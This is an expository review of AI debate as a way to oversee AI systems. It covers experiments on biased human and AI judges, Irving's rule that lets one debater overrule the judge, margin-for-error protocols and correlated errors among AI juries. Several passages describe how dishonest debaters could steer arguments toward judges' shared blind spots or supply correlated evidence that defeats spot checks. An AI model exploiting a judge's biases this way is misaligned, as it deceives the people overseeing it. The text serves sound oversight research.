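*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on people who already had opinions about the subject. The researchers surveyed 650 people about COVID-19 and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views and half were skeptical of them. The judges decided whether factual claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against scientific articles.

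In each debate, one copy of GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another that it was false. Both could cite sources the researchers supplied, and the judge could question them over three rounds. In consultancy, a single copy argued for an answer chosen at random. Judges gave an answer and a confidence rating before and after each session, and the researchers analyzed 448 sessions of each kind.

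| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues report that both mainstream judges and skeptics gained about 7 points from debate compared with their own first answers. Debate's lead over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for skeptics, and the lead among skeptics was not statistically significant. The leads differ mainly because consultancy made mainstream judges worse and skeptics better, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that skeptics were harder to persuade.

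The comparison between skeptical and mainstream judges gives little evidence about whether debate can correct a false belief, because the skeptics' opinions had hardly misled them. Someone who distrusts official advice about the pandemic can still be right about cloth masks, and the skeptics' first answers were only about two points less accurate than those of the mainstream judges.

The answers that judges got wrong at first are more informative. After a debate, judges corrected 62 percent of the wrong answers they had given with low confidence, 50 percent with moderate confidence, and 33 percent with strong confidence. The formula predicts this pattern, since a stronger prior takes more evidence to overturn. The pattern would also appear if only the confident judges discounted evidence.

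The consultancy sessions help distinguish these explanations. When a judge started out wrong and the consultant argued for the right answer, the judge ended up right 75 percent of the time, or 72 percent among skeptics. Most of these judges could evidently accept an argument against their first view. Some of this was probably deference, because consultants who argued for a wrong answer also persuaded judges to abandon about half of their initially right answers.

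### People who know little about the subject

Carro and colleagues studied weaker beliefs in their 2026 experiments on little-known scientific subjects, such as nuclear fusion and mirror life. Participants first chose between two general statements, such as that people have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly at the speed of sound. They then answered a narrower question, read a debate about it and answered again. Each person judged only one debate, so earlier debates could not influence the verdict.

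Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among the 92 people who read a debate (p = .028). It did not change significantly among the 80 people who questioned a consultant (51.3 to 48.8 percent). The debate group started out less accurate and so had more room to improve. The two groups ended 9 points apart, but there were too few people to establish a difference of that size. Consultancy did make people much more confident, raising their average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, even though they were no more accurate.

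Accuracy rose most among judges who held the mistaken general belief, from 20.0 to 44.4 percent, but there were only 45 of them and the change was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Confusion alone could have produced this increase, because people who forget what they believed and guess will be right half the time. But confusion should have lowered the other judges' accuracy, which rose from 61.7 to 70.2 percent. People who judged debates alone before joining a panel also improved, though by less and not significantly.

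The debaters did not know what the judge believed and had no reason to mention a bias. Each had to argue from one of the two general statements, so the truthful debater always attacked the general mistake, whether or not the judge held it. In the debate about American policy on supersonic flight, the truthful debater pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. A judge who accepts that fact is unlikely to keep believing that supersonic airliners never worked. The experiment therefore gave evidence a good chance of correcting a bias that nobody mentioned.

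Carro and colleagues also tested whether the correction carried over to a related question. After the debate about American policy, for example, they asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Among people with the mistaken general belief, 47.9 percent answered the new question correctly, compared with 31.3 percent on the question before the debate. Overall accuracy was 58.4 percent, not significantly better than chance. The debate may have changed what people thought about supersonic aircraft in general, but the experiment was too small to confirm this.

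### An opponent protects mistakes too

Both experiments published enough detail to work out how often people changed a wrong answer and how often they abandoned a right one.

| Experiment | Arrangement | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 45% | 15% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 35% | 11% |
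| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 41% | 44% |

Debate did not correct more mistakes than consultancy in either experiment. Its advantage was that people kept far more of their right answers. This makes sense because one debater always defends what the judge already thinks, which gives the judge reasons to resist the opposing argument, whether that argument is misleading or true. A consultant who happens to be right has no opponent defending the judge's mistake.

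Whether judges share the same mistake therefore matters a great deal for training. Carro and colleagues deliberately recruited about equal numbers of people with the right and the wrong general belief, and the true answer won 58 percent of their debates. If all the judges had held the wrong belief, the true answer would have won about 44 percent, and debaters free to choose their answers would have had reason to defend the false one.

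### AI judges with instructed beliefs

Carro and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI judges, which usually answered correctly even before seeing a debate. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, was right 85 percent of the time. To create judges with mistaken beliefs, the researchers wrote a general belief into each judge's instructions and told it to respond from that perspective. The debaters, both copies of Claude Opus 4.5, again were not told the judge's belief.

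| AI judge | Accuracy before and after debate, correct belief | Accuracy before and after debate, mistaken belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

Debate moved Claude Sonnet 4 further toward whichever belief the researchers had given it. The changes in the table are too small to be statistically significant. When the researchers asked a related question afterward, the changes were larger, and they were significant before correction for multiple tests. GPT-5.2 clearly showed the same pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro moved toward the truth whichever belief it was given, but it still got four out of five questions wrong when that belief was mistaken.

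Claude Sonnet 4 responded differently to a consultant. With the mistaken belief, its accuracy rose from 11 to 21 percent, and with the correct belief it fell from 92 to 75 percent. The judge seems to have partly deferred to whoever was speaking. In a debate, it could always find an argument that fitted its instructions, so it had less reason to change its answer.

These results are hard to apply to beliefs a judge actually holds. The instructions told the judge to rely only on its assigned belief and the debate, not on its general knowledge, but also allowed it to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough. One model may have treated the belief as a role to play, while another gave more weight to the permission to change its mind. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the results may partly reflect how models follow conflicting instructions. If a developer's AI judge held a mistaken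 belief, it would more likely have picked it up in training, and it might have no better knowledge with which to correct it.

Two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B, also preferred the first argument, a role bias that could look like stubbornness. When they held a mistaken belief, they became more accurate only if the argument for the right answer came first. A researcher who used only one order could easily have mistaken this bias for a response to the evidence. Qwen2.5-7B became less accurate in both orders, falling from 45 percent to 22 percent in one and 5 percent in the other.

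It is also unclear how debaters would fare if they knew what the judge believed. Alice could appeal to the judge's mistaken belief, while Bob could try to correct it. Rahman and colleagues tested this with AI judges that imitated their human participants, including their opinions about COVID-19. The judges were right 78.5 percent of the time when the debaters knew the judges' profiles and 77.3 percent when they did not. Knowing the judge may have helped both sides about equally, but nobody had trained these debaters to exploit that knowledge.

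### When the judge already trusts the AI system

A judge may also lean toward an answer because an AI system gave it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew that a system was usually but not always right. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favor information that supports what people already believe. It is broader than belief bias because it also affects what people look for and remember.

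Recchia and colleagues first reexamined an encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who consulted a language model did better than people alone or the model alone. People who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to answer factual exam questions correctly. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer. This strategy can raise accuracy even if nobody catches the model's mistakes, but it helps less as models learn more of what people know.

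They then ran an experiment in which such knowledge would not help much. Each of 192 people answered four questions, about contract law, evidence law, medicine and an invented language called Lojban. The AI system's own answer was right on three of the four. Everybody could question the system before giving a final answer, and half first read arguments it had written for both answers.

Participants were right 71 percent of the time after talking to the system, less than the 75 percent they would have scored by always accepting its answer. Reading both arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy. But when the system was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate than those who had not. This last result comes from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated, but it is close to what debate is supposed to do.

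The arguments made people trust the system less in general. People who read them moved toward its answer by 1.07 on the log-odds scale, compared with 1.60 for people who did not. Starting from 50 percent, the first group would end at 74 percent and the second at 83 percent. Trusting a system that is right three times out of four is a reasonable prior, and people who read both arguments gave less accurate probabilities overall. Evidence for both sides can therefore weaken a justified leaning, which may be acceptable if the system's rare mistakes are the ones that matter.

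The second experiment gave people much more time but no opposing argument. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list of points to investigate that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list did not improve accuracy, which was 73 percent with it and 74 percent without it.

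After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, including participants who could earn an extra $15 for every right answer. Recchia and colleagues think people may have become more confident whenever they found support for any part of the answer, without testing its conclusion. In their Lojban example, a person could confirm the translation of "at the funeral" without learning which verb was right.

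Confirmation bias may not be the whole explanation, because a question that misleads GPT-4 may also mislead someone searching the web. Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer, and they were right 73 percent of the time. If they also became more confident in the same wrong answers, the sources would be at least part of the explanation, though a group of ten is too small to settle this.

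Neither experiment was a full debate, since nobody replied to an opponent. Still, when the AI system was wrong, people benefited from seeing an argument for the other answer, but not from the system's own advice on how to look for mistakes. This is modest evidence for having a rival look for the mistakes, since the rival gains by finding arguments that the judge would not have looked for.

### When evidence works better than a warning

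In the human experiments, people corrected between a third and a half of their wrong answers after a debate, although the debaters did not know what the judge believed. Rahman and colleagues had two AI models classify how the debaters argued, and the most common method was conflicting evidence, which appeared in about two thirds of cases. Arguing about the facts can therefore correct a judge's leaning even when nobody mentions it. None of these experiments compared arguing about the facts with giving a warning, so they don't show whether a warning would have worked better.

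The vacation example suggests that the answer depends on the kind of leaning. Suppose Bob replaces his fourth argument with a warning to the judge about favoring Alaska, and the warning removes a quarter of the leaning. The judge who weighs evidence fairly ends up 43 percent confident in Alaska, compared with 35 percent if Bob had made the argument, so Bob would do better to make it.

Bob's fourth argument moves the judge who discounts his arguments by less than 0.3. If a warning persuaded this judge to give Bob's other three arguments two thirds of their weight instead of one third, confidence in Alaska would fall from 88 to 77 percent. But the judge may also discount the warning, since it comes from Bob. If the warning raised the weight only from one third to four ninths, the judge would still be 87 percent confident in Alaska.

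Bob's best hope with such a judge may be a single decisive fact, if one exists. A fact that is 1,000 times as likely if Bali is the better destination has a strength of 6.9. Even at a third of that strength, it moves the judge by 2.3, more than the original leaning. Added to Bob's other four arguments, it would reduce the judge's confidence in Alaska to 42 percent.

A single fact, such as Concorde's passenger service, can refute the belief that supersonic aircraft never worked, provided the judge believes the report or can check it. Many disputed questions have no such fact, and the case for the right answer rests on many small considerations. A fair-minded judge with a mistaken prior can add these up if the debate is long enough, but a judge who discounts each one may never reach the right answer, even though Bob has the better case and every reason to make it.

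## The view that the rules or the judge must change

Some researchers want to change the rules of debate or the choice of judges, so that a false answer can lose even when no argument can persuade a judge to stop believing it. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, name biased and context-sensitive judgment as one of five bottlenecks in the human supervision of AI. They expect the cognitive and social sciences to play a large part in removing these bottlenecks.

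### When the full judging process is already wrong

In principle, developers could answer a hard question by breaking it into thousands of small ones, asking a person each one, and combining the answers by a fixed rule. That would take too much work, so in debate, two debaters follow a single line of disagreement and the judge settles only the small question at the end of it. At best, this shortcut gives the same answer as the full process, so even a perfect debate repeats any wrong answer the full process would give.

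Geoffrey Irving, the first author of the original debate proposal, made this point in UK AISI's May 2025 post on systematic human error. The theory of debate assumes that the full process gives a safe result when a person answers its questions. Asking more often corrects random mistakes, but if the person is consistently wrong about something, the process has to reach its result through other questions that avoid the weakness. Irving thinks this is a demanding requirement.

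For example, suppose the judge is planning a July trip and believes that the northern lights are visible in Alaska then, when the summer nights there are actually too bright. The judge may know how dark the sky gets in Alaska in July and whether the lights show up in a bright sky, so the process could avoid the mistake, but only if someone thinks to ask about both.

### Letting Bob overrule the judge

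Irving's proposal makes a weaker assumption. The judge may be wrong on a small fraction ε of questions, and nobody needs to know which ones.

1. Alice defends a claim, and Bob tries to show that it is false.
2. Bob marks the questions on which to overrule the judge.
3. The marked questions may make up at most a fraction ε of all questions, counting common questions more heavily than rare ones.
4. When the process needs the judge's answer to a marked question, Bob can replace that answer with any other.
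5. Alice wins only if the claim still holds after these replacements.

Suppose Alice claims that Alaska is the better destination, and everyone agrees that the claim is true if the answer to at least three of five questions is yes. The table shows each question's share of all the questions people ask the judge. The shares are invented, and ε is 5 percent.

| Question about Alaska | Share of all questions | Right answer | Judge's answer |
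|---|---|---|---|
| Is the trip cheaper than one to Bali? | 35% | No | No |
| Can the judge go without a passport? | 30% | Yes | Yes |
| Is the flight shorter? | 20% | Yes | Yes |
| Is the sea warm enough for swimming? | 10% | No | No |
| Are the northern lights visible in July? | 5% | No | Yes |

The judge gives three yes answers, so Alice would win without the new rule. Under the rule, Bob overrules the answer about the northern lights, which leaves only two yes answers, and Alice loses. Bob has no other way to win, because the questions about the passport and the flight are too common to overrule. The rule therefore rewards Bob for finding the rare question that the judge gets wrong. In an ordinary debate, Bob would also have to convince a judge who may have long wanted to see the northern lights.

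If all the judge's mistakes fit within ε, Bob can correct them all, and if he plays perfectly, no false claim will win. But some true claims will also fail, because Bob can overrule correct answers. If the trip were in December, the northern lights would be visible and Alaska's three yes answers would all be correct, but Bob could still overrule one and win. Alice would need a fourth yes to be safe. If the judge might also wrongly answer no to one of the questions, Alice would need all five.

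Irving concludes that if both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when some argument for the claim survives errors on a fraction ε of the questions. He is less sure about debaters with limited ability, who can overrule only a set of questions they can describe efficiently.

Bob can't write down a decision for every question anyone might ask, so Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. Whenever the process needs the judge's answer, it asks Cliff whether to overrule that answer, then resets Cliff to the saved state so that Cliff can't change its policy as the debate develops. Developers can check that Cliff stays within the limit by testing it on a random sample of questions, which requires no human answers. If the limit is 5 percent, Cliff should mark no more than about 50 of 1,000 questions for overruling, and about 100 would be twice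 the limit. However, Cliff has to work out in advance which of the judge's answers will matter, and Irving warns that this could be very hard.

### How to count the judge's mistakes

In the example, ε is a share of the questions people normally ask. Irving points out that trained debaters may ask the judge very different questions, most of which could fall within a small part of the normal range. A judge who is rarely wrong on normal questions may then be wrong on most questions in a debate.

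Counting normal questions can also give Bob too much power. If Alice's whole case concerned the northern lights, Bob could overrule every answer in it, and Alice would lose even if the judge had made no mistakes. Wei Dai gave a more general version in a comment on the post. In that version, the judge always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop running, and the debate is about one program. Only a tiny fraction of all programs are relevant to that one, so Bob could overrule every relevant answer. Alice could win only by proving the claim without the judge's help.

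Developers can observe which questions the trained debaters put to the judge, and could count those instead. Bob could then overrule only a small part of Alice's case, but it becomes harder to believe that the judge is wrong on so few of these questions. Suppose the judge gets 2 percent of ordinary travel questions wrong, all of them about the Arctic. If the debaters steer 40 percent of their debates toward those questions, the judge is wrong 40 percent of the time. With a limit of 5 percent, Bob can correct only one mistake in eight.

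Wei Dai also asked how anyone could choose ε, since many of the questions have no known answers to check the judge against. Irving replied that a team of experts with plenty of time can sometimes produce more accurate answers, which developers could use to roughly estimate the judge's error rate if they know which questions to sample. Otherwise, they could raise ε until debate stops producing useful work and then lower it a little, though Irving admits that this option "isn't amazing."

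Experts would catch the mistake about the northern lights but miss any mistake they share with the judge. The second option shows only how much overruling is possible before the system stops being useful, which may be far less than is needed to correct the judge's mistakes.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected that a single error rate is too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated. Tiredness mostly produces random mistakes, while manipulation can push many answers in the same direction. This matters because Bob can describe "every question about the Arctic" to Cliff but can't predict a tired judge's slips.

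### Arguments with a margin for error

A related approach restricts how Alice may argue. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice supports a claim by breaking it into smaller claims. Bob can then pick one of these to debate further, or win at once by showing that a few small errors would overturn Alice's conclusion. If the debate continues, the debaters repeat the process until a person judges the last claim directly.

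Their example is a claim that counts as true if most published papers on the subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them support it. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and will find an error at least a quarter of the time. But if Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error would reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the new rule, Bob wins by pointing out that the margin is narrow.

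Li and colleagues measure this with fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. If Bob samples well, his chance of picking a false claim is at least 1/ρ at each step, and at least 1/ρ^*d* over *d* steps. In the example with a two-thirds majority, ρ is 4. If Alice breaks claims into 99 parts three times over, a complete check would cover 970,299 claims. Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of finding a false one in each debate, so a few hundred debates would almost certainly expose a false claim. Honest play is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which an earlier protocol for the same kind of problem did not guarantee.

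These results assume that the person's final judgment is correct. If a bias leads the judge to accept 10 of the 17 papers that don't support the claim, Bob's chance of exposing an error falls from 26 to 11 percent. If the judge accepts all 17, Bob can never win, however many times the debate is repeated. A margin for error makes the result depend less on any one judgment, but it can't protect against a bias wider than the margin. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it only collects human judgments and assumes nothing about how people make them. Further progress would therefore require some knowledge of where human judgment fails.

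If the margin is large enough, a rival may not be needed. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, show how a single AI system can prove a result to a much weaker verifier, provided that the result would stay the same if a small fraction of the human answers changed. The verifier can then rely on spot checks. In a simple case, suppose a dishonest system would have to misreport more than 5 percent of the answers to change the result. Checking 60 answers at random would catch it at least 95 percent of the time. But a spot check only compares the reported answer with the one the human judge gives, so it does nothing about the judge's own mistakes.

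Chen and colleagues suggest creating the margin by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. Either could help with the northern lights question, but only if the new wording avoids the mistake or most of the people don't share it. Evidence can have the same problem. A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, argues that an AI system can supply pieces of evidence that pass any independence check a judge could run, yet share enough errors to destroy the margin.

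It is also unclear how much margin human judgments leave in practice. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a list of research priorities, calls for human experiments on how small changes affect such protocols and says the institute knows of no earlier work on this.

### Three judges instead of one

A jury helps most when its members make different mistakes. In the vacation model, a judge with no leaning picks Bali 73 percent of the time. If three such judges vote and their mistakes are independent, the chance *J* that the majority picks Bali is

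*J* = *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

where *p* is one judge's chance of picking Bali. The first term covers a unanimous vote for Bali and the second covers the three ways of splitting two to one in its favor. With *p* = 0.73, the majority picks Bali 82 percent of the time. The table compares this with other juries, in which a leaning has a strength of 2.

| Jury of three | Average judge picks Bali | Majority picks Bali |
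|---|---|---|
| No leanings, independent mistakes | 73% | 82% |
| No leanings, identical mistakes | 73% | 73% |
| One leans toward Alaska, one toward Bali, one toward neither | 65% | 77% |
| All three lean toward Alaska | 27% | 18% |

If two of the three judges lean in opposite directions, their leanings do little harm, because the third judge, who has no leaning, often has the deciding vote. If all three lean toward Alaska, each is more likely to be wrong than right, and voting makes the wrong answer even more likely to win. Adding more judges with the same leaning would increase that likelihood further.

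A jury can therefore be more accurate on average but easier to exploit. Suppose all three judges are unbiased on four out of five questions and lean toward the wrong answer on the fifth. Voting raises overall accuracy from 64 to 69 percent, so the jury would look better on an ordinary test. But on the questions where the judges lean the wrong way, a debater with the wrong answer wins 82 percent of the time instead of 73. Training would give debaters more reason to steer toward those questions.

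In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026), a talk at Cambridge, Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, warned that debaters can steer arguments toward a judge's blind spots. He proposed juries as a partial remedy, but added that voting can amplify a bias that the jurors share. He developed the argument with Kristin Witte and Elif Akata in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, that paper shows that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and suggests that diverse juries may reduce the risk. Voudouris, Witte and Akata also consider it crucial to test juries on the worst claims a debater could steer toward, since good average results would not be enough.

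AI judges are cheap to add to a jury, but they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. A common formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.21 provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 in a panel of nine, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5 percent of the total. If their errors were independent, the expected number of such items would be less than one.

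Using judges from different companies doesn't solve the problem of correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, including those from different providers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise reports that mixing model families did not make errors independent when the judges had the same instructions. In juries of copies of the model Qwen3, the correlation was at least 0.94 on one test, so five copies were barely more useful than one.

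### How juries did after real debates

Carro and colleagues also tested juries in their 2026 experiments. They combined verdicts that people had reached alone, both by simple majority and by giving more weight to confident votes. In separate sessions, people discussed the debate with one another or with two AI models before giving a final answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, counting group decisions for the two votes and individual answers for the discussions.

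| Arrangement | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| People in discussion with one another | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| People in discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Both kinds of voting improved significantly from before the debate to after it (p = .028). Both gained about 19.4 points, so confidence-weighted voting ended higher only because it started higher. Discussion added little in either arrangement.

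Most of the improvement seems to come from the debates, not the voting. The published figures imply that individual jurors were right about 47 percent of the time before the debate and 61 percent after it. Before the debate, most of their verdicts were wrong, and the majority vote was less accurate than the average juror, as the three-judge calculation would predict. After the debate, most were right, and a jury was more accurate than one person by roughly 1 percentage point with a simple majority vote and 4 with a weighted vote.

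Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy in these experiments, where 74 percent of the verdicts that people gave with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were correct. But consultants in the same study raised people's confidence without raising their accuracy, and training debaters to win a vote weighted by confidence would reward them for doing the same.

Voting brought the AI juries no significant gain and mostly preserved any mistake the majority started with. The researchers again told the judges what to believe and composed the panels so that one side had a majority of one. The mistaken side had the majority in half of the panels, so judges who followed their instructions would be right about half the time. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose from 50.5 to 53.8 percent under majority voting and from 52.5 to 55.3 percent under weighted voting. Seven copies did not do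 significantly better than three.

Discussion helped AI judges only when the panel was diverse. Accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 percent (p = .006) in seven-judge panels drawn from five different models, but did not change significantly in panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 (50.9 to 48.1 percent). In the uniform panels, minority judges who were right switched to the majority's answer 16.5 percent of the time, compared with 8.6 percent for those who were wrong. In the diverse panels, those figures were 11.1 and 27.8 percent, so discussion corrected more mistakes than it caused. Accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent when three copies of the same model had to reach a consensus.

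This is encouraging for diverse juries but doesn't show why they did better. The judges in the diverse panels differed in both demographic profile and underlying model. Some of those models also gave up a mistaken belief they had been instructed to hold more readily than Claude Sonnet 4 did, so the panels may have gained from having better members. Carro and colleagues didn't test voting in diverse panels, and they regard their jury results as preliminary. Voudouris worries about debaters trained to look for mistakes that the judges share, and these debaters had no such training.

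### Which change suits which bias

A jury is unlikely to correct a style bias that most people share. A better judge is more promising, as are word limits when the bias is toward length. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports that one measure of bias toward padded answers fell from 0.547 with a very small model to roughly 0.13 with a much stronger one, so capability reduced the bias but did not remove it. Human judges might do better if they looked for contradictions. In the detective debates of Liu and colleagues, 9 of the 19 judges (47%) who cited a flaw in the reasoning to explain their verdict sided with the debater using a rhetorical device, compared with 104 of 162 (64%) in a larger group. This difference is consistent with the idea that looking for contradictions helps, but 19 judges are too few to rely on.

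For a bias toward the first or last speaker, swapping the order works better than adding judges who all read the debate in the same order. A jury can combine the two methods if half its members read the debate in each order. A judge who sides too readily with a critic needs a different correction. *Can we trust the judge?*, a forum post, proposes modeling human judges with signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. A judge may be good at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and still reject too many of both. Developers could test for this on problems with known answers and then require stronger objections before a solution loses.

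The best remedy for a judge's bias toward one answer depends on how widespread the bias is. If the judge is wrong about only a few topics, such as the Arctic in summer, Bob's right to overrule some answers works well. If different people lean in different directions, a mixed jury is simpler and doesn't require Bob to find the mistake. Neither remedy helps much when nearly everyone prefers the same wrong answer and this affects most of the debate's questions. Bob would run out of answers he could overrule, and a jury would make the wrong verdict more certain. Assigning the debaters opposing answers would at least keep one of them arguing for the truth.

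To detect a bias that the judges share, developers need some answers from another source. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share, then choosing a voting method before moving on to new questions. The best method depends on whether most of the judges share an error or only a few do. But trusted examples must come from questions that somebody can already answer, and the judges may share other mistakes on questions that nobody can answer.
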